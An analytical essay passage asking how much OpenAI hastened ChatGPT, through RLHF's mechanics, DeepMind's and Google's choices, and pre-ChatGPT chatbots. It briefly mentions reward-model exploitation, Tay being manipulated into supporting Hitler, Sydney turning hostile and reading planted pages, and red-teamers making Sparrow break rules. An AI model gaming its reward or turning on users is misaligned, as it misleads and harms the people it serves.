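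A former DeepMind employee offers another explanation in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay written after ChatGPT's release. The essay assumes that DeepMind had the skills and resources but argues that it lacked a reason to choose this project. With Go and protein folding, everyone could agree on what counted as success, and achieving it would lead to a paper in a top journal. A language model had no such target, and nobody knew how long it would need to train before it did anything remarkable. Academic reviewers also tended to dismiss large systems as "just engineering". OpenAI cared less about academic prestige, and in 2019 it had something to prove because many people thought it lacked a clear focus.

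If this is right, GPT-3 gave DeepMind a target as well as encouragement, because researchers could propose a model that would beat it on standard tests, as Gopher did. Without GPT-3, they would have had to convince a chief executive who doubted that text was enough, and they would have been proposing a model much larger than any yet built, with no agreed way to tell whether it had succeeded. That makes the slower case for DeepMind more plausible than Cottier's interval suggests.

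But Hassabis's doubts didn't stop his staff from starting the project in 2019. GPT-2 was already public by then, and each further step cost little compared with DeepMind's budget. The team could have trained a model of 20 or 50 billion parameters, shown that it worked, and asked for more.

### How far ahead Google seemed

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in California in spring 2026, produced testimony and emails about the company's early years. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, accused it of betraying its purpose as a charity. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

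Both sides in the trial described Google as far ahead in AI when OpenAI was founded. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the court he almost didn't start the company because Google's lead made it seem hopeless. Musk once wrote in an email that OpenAI was not a "serious counterweight" to Google's DeepMind. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* found that fear of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was a recurring theme in the trial documents. According to one message, there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed him down.

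This is good evidence that Google had the means to build something like GPT-3, but weak evidence that it would soon have done so. The founders were worried about general AI, where Google's best-known successes were at games, and most of their fears date from before GPT-2. DeepMind's lead may even have made it less likely to gamble on language models. Mallaby said at a book launch that DeepMind was "way ahead" of OpenAI in its early years and didn't really worry about competition until ChatGPT (transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*). If so, GPT-3 influenced DeepMind's research without alarming its leaders.

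The founders also overestimated how much money they would need to catch up. In another email, which OpenAI later published, Musk told his colleagues, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it" (Fortune, 2024). Cottier estimates that compute for the whole GPT-3 project cost OpenAI about $49 million. Google's greater wealth was therefore less of an advantage than Musk supposed, at least for GPT-3.

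The trial is more informative about a world in which nobody founded OpenAI. Altman's hesitation suggests that this could easily have happened. Google badly wanted to keep Ilya Sutskever, who testified, according to Wang, that he had turned down $6 million a year there to join OpenAI. He has said that what was missing in the early days of deep learning was conviction that existing methods would work with enough data and compute. If he had stayed, Google would have had at least one person with that conviction.

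### Motives and memory

Musk and Altman were opponents in court, but both had reasons to stress Google's dominance. It helped Musk to argue that the world had needed a charity to counter Google, and it helped OpenAI to argue that no charity could have raised enough money to compete. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of Google's dominance than it seems. The emails are better evidence of what they believed at the time, although each side chose the ones that helped its case.

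People involved in language models have mixed motives too. OpenAI deserves more credit for ChatGPT, but more blame for any race that followed, if nobody else would have built a similar system for years. Google's researchers may prefer to think that they could have built one whenever they liked. Gwern championed scaling, and looks more perceptive if everyone else missed its importance. Mallaby spent more than 30 hours with Hassabis and none with Altman, though he also interviewed about a hundred others, including people who had worked with Altman.

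Statements that don't flatter the speaker deserve more weight. Irving gave a rival lab part of the credit for his own team's model. Hassabis admitted that he had misjudged the most important development in his field. His explanation makes the mistake sound reasonable, though, because he presents the success of language models as a surprising fact about the world.

Memory probably biases the interviews towards a short delay. Gwern recalled that many researchers first called GPT-3 disappointing, within six months were explaining how they had predicted it all along, and by 2022 found it boringly obvious that larger models work better. Turc told Cottier in 2022 that GPT-3 hadn't been surprising, which was one of Cottier's two reasons for lowering his estimate. Turc may have remembered accurately, but hindsight would produce the same answer.

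If we give less weight to Turc's remark and more to Hassabis's doubts, GPT-3 more plausibly sped DeepMind up by about a year than by six months. Without GPT-3, DeepMind would then have finished a model like Gopher around the end of 2021, about 19 months after the GPT-3 paper actually came out. This assumes that OpenAI still published GPT-2 and the scaling laws, and that Irving still moved to DeepMind. Otherwise, the delay would probably have been longer.

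## Whether human feedback was needed, and who else was working on it

If DeepMind had trained a model like Gopher by the end of 2021 without GPT-3's example, it would still have had only a base model, which somebody would have had to turn into an assistant. OpenAI used RLHF for this, and the estimate of three to seven years assumes that OpenAI never invested in it. The lack of that investment would matter little if other labs were about to develop RLHF themselves, or if a simpler method would have worked nearly as well.

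### How OpenAI tuned InstructGPT

OpenAI (2022) wrote in its short post announcing ChatGPT that it had trained the model the same way as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the details of the earlier model's training, which turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps with the help of about 40 contractors.

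OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, such as a request for five ideas to regain enthusiasm for a career, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers.

Next, contractors ranked answers that the model had produced. They saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each one gave OpenAI between 6 and 36 comparisons. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. For each pair, the loss is

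loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other answer, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person would prefer y_w. If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31; if it scores it one point lower, they are 27% and 1.31. Training reduces the average loss, which pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

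In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read these answers, so the model can practise on as many as OpenAI can afford to generate. But the reward model only approximates what people like, and a language model that practises against it for long enough may find answers that score well and are bad. OpenAI therefore had the model maximise

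r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave the same answer after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model, and β sets its size. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, because otherwise the model got worse at tasks such as translation.

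Example answers teach a model what to imitate, while rankings also teach it what to avoid. OpenAI gave another reason not to rely on examples, which is that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the person writing the example knows. A model that learns to imitate a well-informed person may learn to sound well informed even about things it doesn't know.

None of this required much computing. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 0.13% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the reinforcement learning took 1.6%. If GPT-3's final run cost $12 million, as Cottier estimates, these steps would have cost about $16,000 and $200,000 at the same prices. Contractors and failed experiments cost extra, but any lab with the money to train the base model could also afford to tune it.

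### Who developed it

OpenAI was never the only lab working on learning from human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours. Three of the six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind.

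OpenAI then took the lead in applying the method to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported that people preferred its tuned summarisers to supervised ones, and even to summaries written by people, but not to a trivial program that copied the first three sentences of the article. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used a larger set of comparisons, mostly of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred its models' summaries to human-written ones and to those of much larger models that had only supervised fine-tuning. According to Paul Christiano, who was running the team, the method seemed ready for use in products by then.

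Between 2016 and 2020, researchers outside OpenAI tried using human feedback as a reward for dialogue, translation, story writing and several other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI list more than half a dozen such projects, and describe their own work as a direct application of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to a broad range of language tasks. The idea was already common, and OpenAI's contribution was to use it on a very large model and on whatever requests its customers sent.

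Two other labs, Anthropic and DeepMind, had tuned assistants with RLHF before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed assistants as a way of studying alignment and tried out simple methods. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) described a full RLHF assistant that Anthropic updated weekly with fresh feedback. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), reported that this training significantly improved the assistant's ability to follow instructions. In September 2022, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot tuned with RLHF and a set of written rules.

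These projects look like multiple discovery, but the people involved had close ties to OpenAI. Amanda Askell worked on both InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant. Geoffrey Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind nearly three years before Sparrow appeared. Jan Leike moved the other way. He co-wrote the 2017 paper at DeepMind and later led the OpenAI team that produced InstructGPT.

A critic of Christiano's argued in 2023 that no lab focused on making AI more capable had set up RLHF independently, and that Anthropic didn't count because it had many of the same staff as OpenAI. This objection is fair if we imagine that nobody founded OpenAI. It is weaker if we imagine that OpenAI existed but dropped RLHF after the 2017 paper, because DeepMind would still have employed half of the people who wrote it, and Irving and Leike would both have wanted to continue the work somewhere.

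### How much it improved the answers

The most famous result in the InstructGPT paper is that contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to respond. Tuning therefore appears to have been worth more than a hundredfold increase in size. In January 2020, Google had a chatbot twice as large as the small InstructGPT model, so perhaps it could have tuned that chatbot instead of building a larger one.

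Contractors judged which answer better served the request, and an untuned GPT-3 often didn't attempt the request at all. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote more requests for stories. A small model that follows requests can therefore win this comparison against a large one that doesn't, despite having less knowledge. On a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than an untuned model of the same size, while the larger ones improved.

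A fairer test of RLHF is to compare it with supervised fine-tuning of the same base model. The results for the largest models were:

| Comparison | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 without examples in its prompt | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning only | 73% |

Two contractors judging the same pair of answers agreed only about 73% of the time, so even a clearly better model could not have won every comparison. A 73% win rate over the supervised model is therefore large.

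The reward model's formula gives a rough estimate of how much each training stage contributed. If people choose as the formula assumes, a win rate of p corresponds to a score difference of ln(p/(1 − p)). InstructGPT then scores ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.7 points higher than GPT-3 and ln(0.734/0.266) ≈ 1.0 points higher than the supervised model, so the steps after supervised fine-tuning produced about 60% of the total improvement. But the win rates are not fully consistent. The 71% in the middle row implies that GPT-3 with examples is slightly better than the supervised model, whereas contractors rated it worse. The data therefore support only a rough estimate of perhaps half.

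The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of extra data. The supervised model learned from answers to 13,000 prompts, while InstructGPT learned from those and from rankings for 33,000 prompts. A lab that didn't know about RLHF could have spent the same money on more example answers, or on selecting the model's best answers.

### Tuning without reinforcement learning

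Other groups were already using supervised learning to teach language models to follow instructions. In 2021, Google's FLAN and the BigScience collaboration's T0 project each rewrote dozens of existing research datasets as instructions with correct answers. Google used its set to tune a model with 137 billion parameters, nearly as many as GPT-3. Such studies consistently found that tuning a model on many tasks improved its performance on tasks it had not seen.

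But training on either dataset didn't produce a good assistant. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each and tested the resulting models on requests from OpenAI's customers. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Both versions were only about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt.

The lack of reinforcement learning does not explain this, because OpenAI's own supervised model also beat both of them. Research datasets contain mostly questions with short answers that a computer can mark. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming. Thirteen thousand realistic prompts were worth more than a million unrealistic ones. (OpenAI ran this test on its own customers' prompts, which favoured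 models that it had trained on similar prompts.)

OpenAI had an advantage here over a potential rival because it had been selling access to GPT-3 and could see what people typed. The advantage was not decisive, because customers rarely gave instructions to the untuned model. OpenAI therefore had to ask its contractors to write the first batch of prompts, and another lab could have hired contractors to do the same.

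Google came closer to a useful method with LaMDA. It paid people to rate the chatbot's replies and trained the model to predict the ratings, so it could discard unsafe replies and choose the best of the rest. This method uses human judgments without reinforcement learning. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that LaMDA had seemed very good at chat but more suited to playing characters for fun than to helping someone rewrite their code. That fits the ratings Google collected, which were mostly about whether the conversation was sensible and interesting.

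The best evidence about supervised tuning comes from OpenAI's own products. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen et al., 2023) uses OpenAI's documentation to explain how the company trained each model it sold. The InstructGPT models text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were trained with a method OpenAI called FeedME. Contractors rated the model's answers from 1 to 7, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on those that scored 7, along with answers written by people. Of the models in this series, text-davinci-003 was the first to be trained with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI released it only a few days before ChatGPT. Between the publication of the InstructGPT paper and that release, OpenAI's customers were mostly using a supervised substitute for the RLHF that the paper described.

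Ye and colleagues compared these models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task. Text-davinci-003, the version with reinforcement learning, was about level with text-davinci-002 on most of them and worse on two. In one test, the models read laptop reviews and judged what the writer thought of particular features. Without any examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 86% right, text-davinci-003 got 84%, and the base model they both came from got 93%. Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF made answers more like a person's without adding much ability.

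Ouyang and colleagues found that tasks like these are unrepresentative of what people want from an assistant, so the result is weak evidence about ChatGPT's appeal. It does show that the model's knowledge and reasoning did not come from RLHF. Some form of tuning was still needed, because the original GPT-3 often gave no usable answer on these tests unless the prompt ended with a cue such as the word "Answer".

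Researchers also tried richer kinds of feedback. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a person commented on a model's answer, the model wrote several revisions, and a program picked the one that best reflected the comment. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the chosen revisions. The method needed a very large model. In a test of removing offensive words from a sentence as instructed, GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and a version with 6.7 billion parameters only 8.7%.

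Later work suggests that the reinforcement learning step can be replaced. Direct preference optimization, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, uses the same loss as InstructGPT's reward model but needs no separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to give it since tuning began. Meta combined this method with supervised fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and chose not to use PPO or similar algorithms because they were more complex. Llama 3.1 was the first downloadable model comparable to GPT-4, so developers can evidently make a first-rate assistant without RLHF in its original form. They still rely on people's comparisons of answers, however. Direct preference optimization was also an attempt to simplify RLHF, so it might not have been found by 2022 if OpenAI had not made RLHF popular.

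### Christiano's argument

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. Two years later he defended that work against people who thought it had hastened dangerous AI by making language models profitable. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues.

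He had seen direct comparisons of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and thought the difference was real but modest. Other changes seemed much more important to him. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users, whereas the earlier models were for software developers, and had made it easy for anyone to try. The public had also not noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3, so people saw a lot of progress at once. Earlier chatbots had disappointed people mainly because their base models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

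People who built ChatGPT have said similar things. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike pointed out that developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year, and Schulman said that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable but that standard tests showed no great difference in ability. A third member of the team, Liam Fedus, said that adding conversational data had "a big positive impact". A lab can add conversations to supervised training just as easily.

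Schulman later told Patel that conversation helped because it made the task clearer. The instruction models' task, roughly to continue a text in a helpful way, was confusing, including for the people labelling the data. Everyone already had an idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so labellers of conversations agreed more easily on what they wanted, and the model behaved more consistently.

Patel also asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "pretty close" without reinforcement learning, but that it would have been "non-trivial". He thought a single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model has trouble imitating text unlike what it would write itself. The developer would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's answers.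 This supports Christiano's conclusion, but such repeated editing is more work than his phrase "supervised learning on good dialogs" suggests.

### The argument that RLHF made chatbots usable

The critic who doubted that other labs had developed RLHF independently also thought Christiano was measuring the wrong thing. Chatbots before ChatGPT had failed largely because they said offensive or controversial things, and the critic thought RLHF gave developers much finer control over this. Writing enough good dialogues to cover every provocation would have taken far more work. Another participant suggested that RLHF and training on written dialogues might differ only modestly in the quality of their best answers, but more in how often they produce terrible ones, which partly determines whether companies release a product.

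Some of the evidence from OpenAI fits this. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the model had learned to refuse many requests through its training on human preferences. Before the launch, the team checked that ChatGPT seemed somewhat more factual and safer than other models, which helped them decide to release it. In the InstructGPT paper, the tuned models made things up in 21% of answers that should have relied only on a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But GPT-3 was untuned, so supervised fine-tuning may explain part of the difference.

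In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine, known by its internal name Sydney, that was soon hostile to users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had tuned it without RLHF, which would make it a natural experiment. If so, the critic argued, the next best method had produced a chatbot that was not commercially viable.

Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, and that supervised tuning on highly rated answers could have done much better. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, but text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, which OpenAI and Google had trained without RLHF, did not. Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in running on a newer OpenAI model and reading web pages, some of which users had planted for it to find. Because of these differences, and because we can only guess how it was trained, Sydney is poor evidence about RLHF. It is better evidence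 about release decisions, because if Gwern guessed right, a large and cautious company was willing to launch a chatbot without RLHF. But Microsoft was by then racing to exploit ChatGPT's success, and might have waited if nobody had launched a chatbot.

Christiano and the critic both had a stake in whether RLHF was essential to ChatGPT. Christiano would bear more responsibility for the race that followed if it was, and the critic had spent two years warning people that it would be. Schulman's opinion is worth more than either of theirs, because he specialised in reinforcement learning, so he had no obvious reason to play down its importance, and he knew what his team had tried.

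### How long losing RLHF would have delayed a chatbot

Suppose OpenAI had dropped RLHF after the 2017 paper but still trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when it did. GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022, and by March customers were using a version fine-tuned with supervised learning. To turn that version into a chatbot, OpenAI would have needed dialogues and several rounds of editing. The work on its actual chat assistant took most of 2022, so supervised tuning might have taken a few months longer than that, or no longer at all.

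The delay would have been longer if supervised tuning had proved too unreliable for a public product, because somebody would have had to work out RLHF for large language models. Anthropic published its RLHF assistant in April 2022, little more than a year after its founding, but its staff had done this kind of work before. A team starting from the 2017 paper might have needed 18 months.

Schulman's answer suggests that supervised tuning would probably have been good enough. Giving that a probability of 75%, with a delay of three months, and the other case 25%, the expected delay is

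0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 18 ≈ 7 months

With even odds, the estimated delay is between 10 and 11 months. The inputs are judgments, but the estimate stays under a year unless RLHF was both indispensable and very hard to reproduce. A three-year delay is hard to believe, because it would mean that no lab found an adequate substitute and that DeepMind did nothing with a method it had helped to invent, even after large models had made that method valuable.

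If the base model had also been late, a lab could have worked on tuning while it waited, and Google was already tuning a very large model on instructions in 2021. But RLHF might not have been ready in time, since a lab with only weak language models could have found it as unpromising as OpenAI's 2017 prototype. Up to a year of RLHF work could then have come after the base model instead of alongside it. Labs with the most to lose from an offensive or false answer would have been the most likely to insist on that extra year, because RLHF's advantage over supervised tuning was probably greatest in avoiding such answers.

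## Chatbots that other labs built before ChatGPT, and why most stayed private

Google had been testing chatbots on its own staff since before GPT-3, but it had more to lose from an offensive or false answer than any start-up did. By November 2022, DeepMind and Anthropic also had working chatbots, and Meta and a start-up called Character.AI had opened theirs to the public. If any of these was as good as ChatGPT, the technology already existed and only needed a company willing to release it.

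| Chatbot | Developer | Working by | Parameters | Who could use it before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google | Jan 2020 | 2.6 billion | Google staff |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | 137 billion | Google staff and a few outside testers |
| LMChat | DeepMind | about late 2021 | unknown | Staff only |
| Claude | Anthropic | mid-2022 | undisclosed | Staff and selected testers |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | Aug 2022 | 175 billion | The public, through a demo |
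| Sparrow | DeepMind | Sept 2022 | 70 billion | Staff and paid raters |
| Character.AI | Character Technologies | Sept 2022 | undisclosed | Anyone |
| Galactica | Meta | Nov 2022 | 120 billion | Anyone, for three days |

### Meena and LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started the chatbot Meena as a side project around 2018. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) reports that it was trained on 40 billion words of social media conversations. The researchers asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, while a reply about Roger Federer can be both. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best of the older chatbots.

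The team also compared many versions of Meena and found that the better a version predicted text, the higher it scored. They concluded that better prediction alone might be enough to reach a human-level score. So four months before the GPT-3 paper, Google had its own reason to build larger language models, at least for chatbots.

The Meena team at Google wanted to release the chatbot, if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because they thought it fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The article's source was Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's product manager until 2020.

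Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, then joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA. The new model was about 50 times larger than Meena and learned from nearly 40 times as many words (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented LaMDA at the company's annual conference in May 2021, but the audience saw only two prerecorded conversations, in which the model played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane.

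De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not approve a public demo. Google considered releasing a version at its May 2022 conference but decided against it. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient, said Google held back because of the controversy over his conclusions. Google later fired him for publishing his conversations with LaMDA. By September, Google was only gradually letting outsiders try LaMDA, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new chatbot is "more helpful, correct, and harmless"*.

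### DeepMind and Anthropic

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for OpenAI's coding product Codex, worked at DeepMind for six years. In August 2026 he wrote on X that DeepMind had built something similar to ChatGPT, called LMChat, a year before ChatGPT came out. IT之家's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人* (2026), a Chinese news report about the post, says DeepMind never released it because the company worried that it would compete with Google Search, and because Google did not let DeepMind release products that might disrupt its existing business.

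The date is plausible, because DeepMind had finished training Gopher in December 2020 and found that it could turn the model into a simple chatbot with a hand-written prompt. But Sottiaux now works for a competitor. DeepMind has not published any tests of LMChat, so it could have been anything from a rough internal tool to a near-finished product.

DeepMind published tests of Sparrow, a chatbot that could search Google and show the evidence for its answers, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). Sparrow followed 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. Its developers presented it as research and warned that the rules would need substantial expansion before anyone used them in the real world.

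Anthropic had a working version of Claude by mid-2022 but did not offer it to customers until March 2023. The company has since said that it wanted more time for safety testing and did not want to set off a race.

### The chatbots that anyone could try

Meta was less cautious, and in August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3 on a public web page and released the model for others to download. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022) report that it was the same size as GPT-3, could search the internet and had a long-term memory. People rated it above earlier chatbots of its kind. BlenderBot 3 was free and came from one of the best-known companies in the world, but it caused nothing like the excitement that ChatGPT did. Evidently, a large model and a public chat page were not enough to attract that much interest.

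Meta's next attempt, Galactica, went worse. Released on 15 November 2022, it was trained on scientific papers and could write summaries and encyclopedia articles. Scientists soon showed that it produced nonsense that sounded confident, and Meta took the demo down within three days. Galactica was not a general chatbot, but it gave managers at other companies who feared a bad reception a fresh example of one, two weeks before ChatGPT was released.

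De Freitas and Shazeer left Google to found Character.AI because Google would not release LaMDA. Pichai had asked them to stay but didn't promise a public release. They incorporated the company in November 2021 and opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022. Users could talk to imitations of Socrates or a psychologist, or create their own characters. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

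Character.AI released a public product only ten months after it was incorporated. Its founders had years of experience with LaMDA, which most start-ups would lack, but they couldn't take Google's model or computers with them. Although Character.AI's product launched before ChatGPT and was built on a large language model, it does not count as a ChatGPT-like system because it offered entertainment more than help with essays or code.

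### How they compared with ChatGPT

OpenAI published no paper on ChatGPT, and its rivals had tested their chatbots before it existed, so the papers contain no direct comparisons. The tests also measured different things. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time by the Meena team's measure. The team added the score for specific replies to catch this, but a chatbot could do well on both measures without being able to write an essay.

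Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA more broadly, also measuring how interesting and safe its answers were and how often authoritative sources supported its factual claims. Tuning on people's ratings brought its conversational quality closer to that of crowdworkers, but it remained below human level on safety and factual support.

Raters judged that 78% of the answers Sparrow gave with evidence were plausible and supported by that evidence. The other 22% is hard to compare with InstructGPT's 21% rate of making things up, because InstructGPT was working from text the user supplied, while Sparrow had to find its own sources. When people deliberately tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. Glaese and colleagues limited Sparrow to finding information. It may have been better than ChatGPT at answering questions about recent events, but there is no evidence that it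 could match ChatGPT's range.

The few outsiders who used LaMDA had mixed opinions of it. Google invited the novelist Robin Sloan and several other authors to try a writing tool based on it. Sloan found the tool of little use (O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). Other writers liked it for research, such as listing rabbit breeds and their magical qualities, but found its prose full of clichés. Sloan thought ChatGPT also fell far short of a human literary assistant, so these opinions don't show that LaMDA was worse than ChatGPT.

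People who worked on LaMDA remember it more fondly. ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* reported that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later worked at Google, called it "genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT". In *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Kantrowitz introduced an interview with Nemade by describing Google's chatbot as equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better. But Nemade stopped working on it in 2020 and Suleyman left Google before ChatGPT came out, so neither could have compared the two while working on LaMDA. John Schulman's impression that LaMDA was good at chat but less suited to practical work fits the published tests better.

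### Why Google held back

Nemade told Kantrowitz that leaders were always thinking about public relations, and that they remembered Tay. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the personality of a teenager, in 2016 and withdrew it after users got it to support Hitler. Google had its own controversies. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, said Google had fired her over a paper about the risks of large language models. Google denied this. Lemoine's claims about LaMDA brought more bad publicity in 2022.

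Google's chatbots also made mistakes. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, said they were not always accurate by the standards of search and had some safety problems, according to Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026). Some tools based on LaMDA recommended restaurants that did not exist. In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had invested too little after inventing the transformer and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

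Brin's explanation deserves some weight because he was admitting a mistake, whereas executives who talk about high standards make the delay sound like a virtue. But by then he had not been closely involved in running the company for years, so he may not have known the details of each decision.

The most cynical explanation is that Google was protecting its income. Its parent company had revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on links, including advertisements. Suleyman recalled that about half the people at Google were sceptical of LaMDA, some because they expected it to undermine search. Sottiaux's account of the rule at DeepMind points to this motive even more directly.

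Fear of embarrassment explains some of Google's refusals better than this motive does. De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, which would hardly have reduced the number of searches. A demo limited to a few topics would have been little threat either. At DeepMind, which had a smaller public profile and no search engine, the rule about Google's business may have mattered more.

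The same fears did not stop Google for long after ChatGPT came out. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks later, and said it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect. Chatbots still made mistakes, but ChatGPT had shown that millions of people would tolerate them. ChatGPT also threatened Google's search business whether or not Google released a chatbot. We would therefore expect Google to change course whether it had been worried about its reputation, its revenue or both.

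Accuracy was also a poor predictor of whether people would want a chatbot. Dexter Thillien, a technology analyst, thought in early 2023 that ChatGPT's answers were too inaccurate and out of date to seriously threaten Google's search business. If Google had built ChatGPT and judged it as a search engine, it might have kept the chatbot private too.

### Why OpenAI released when it did

OpenAI had less to protect because it had no search business, and it was already selling access to its models. Nemade thought OpenAI cared much less about public relations than Google did, and was willing to release something and then improve it with its users.

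OpenAI also feared that another company would upstage it. According to a *Book review* on LessWrong, Mallaby reports in his biography of Hassabis that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch the chatbot it had built.

If this is right, competition brought ChatGPT forward, but perhaps by only about three and a half months, because without the rumour OpenAI might have waited until it released GPT-4. The story also shows that Anthropic, the rival OpenAI feared most, either wasn't ready to release its chatbot or had decided not to, so a working chatbot was poor evidence that a lab was about to launch one.

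ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI. Two months after the launch, it had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to the figures Willison considered most reliable. As Mallaby put it, "Once ChatGPT had been embraced by consumers, the incentives for gradualism crumbled." Before then, each lab could be careful without falling behind, as long as the others were careful too. The same would have been true without OpenAI, except that each lab would have had one fewer rival to worry about.

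### What rivals had ready

Google declared a "code red" in December 2022, and Pichai moved teams from other work to AI. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Testing Apprentice Bard* (2023) reported that the LaMDA team was instructed in a memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT over other projects, and even to skip some unrelated meetings. Employees were soon testing a chatbot called Apprentice Bard that looked similar to ChatGPT.

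Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023. Its first demonstration, which Fortune (2023) called "demoralizing", contained a factual error, and staff questioned Pichai about the company's plans at a meeting the next month. Bard opened to the public on 21 March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT, to tepid reviews. In an interview reproduced in News Sniffer's *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment*, Pichai compared Bard to a souped-up Honda Civic in a race with more powerful cars.

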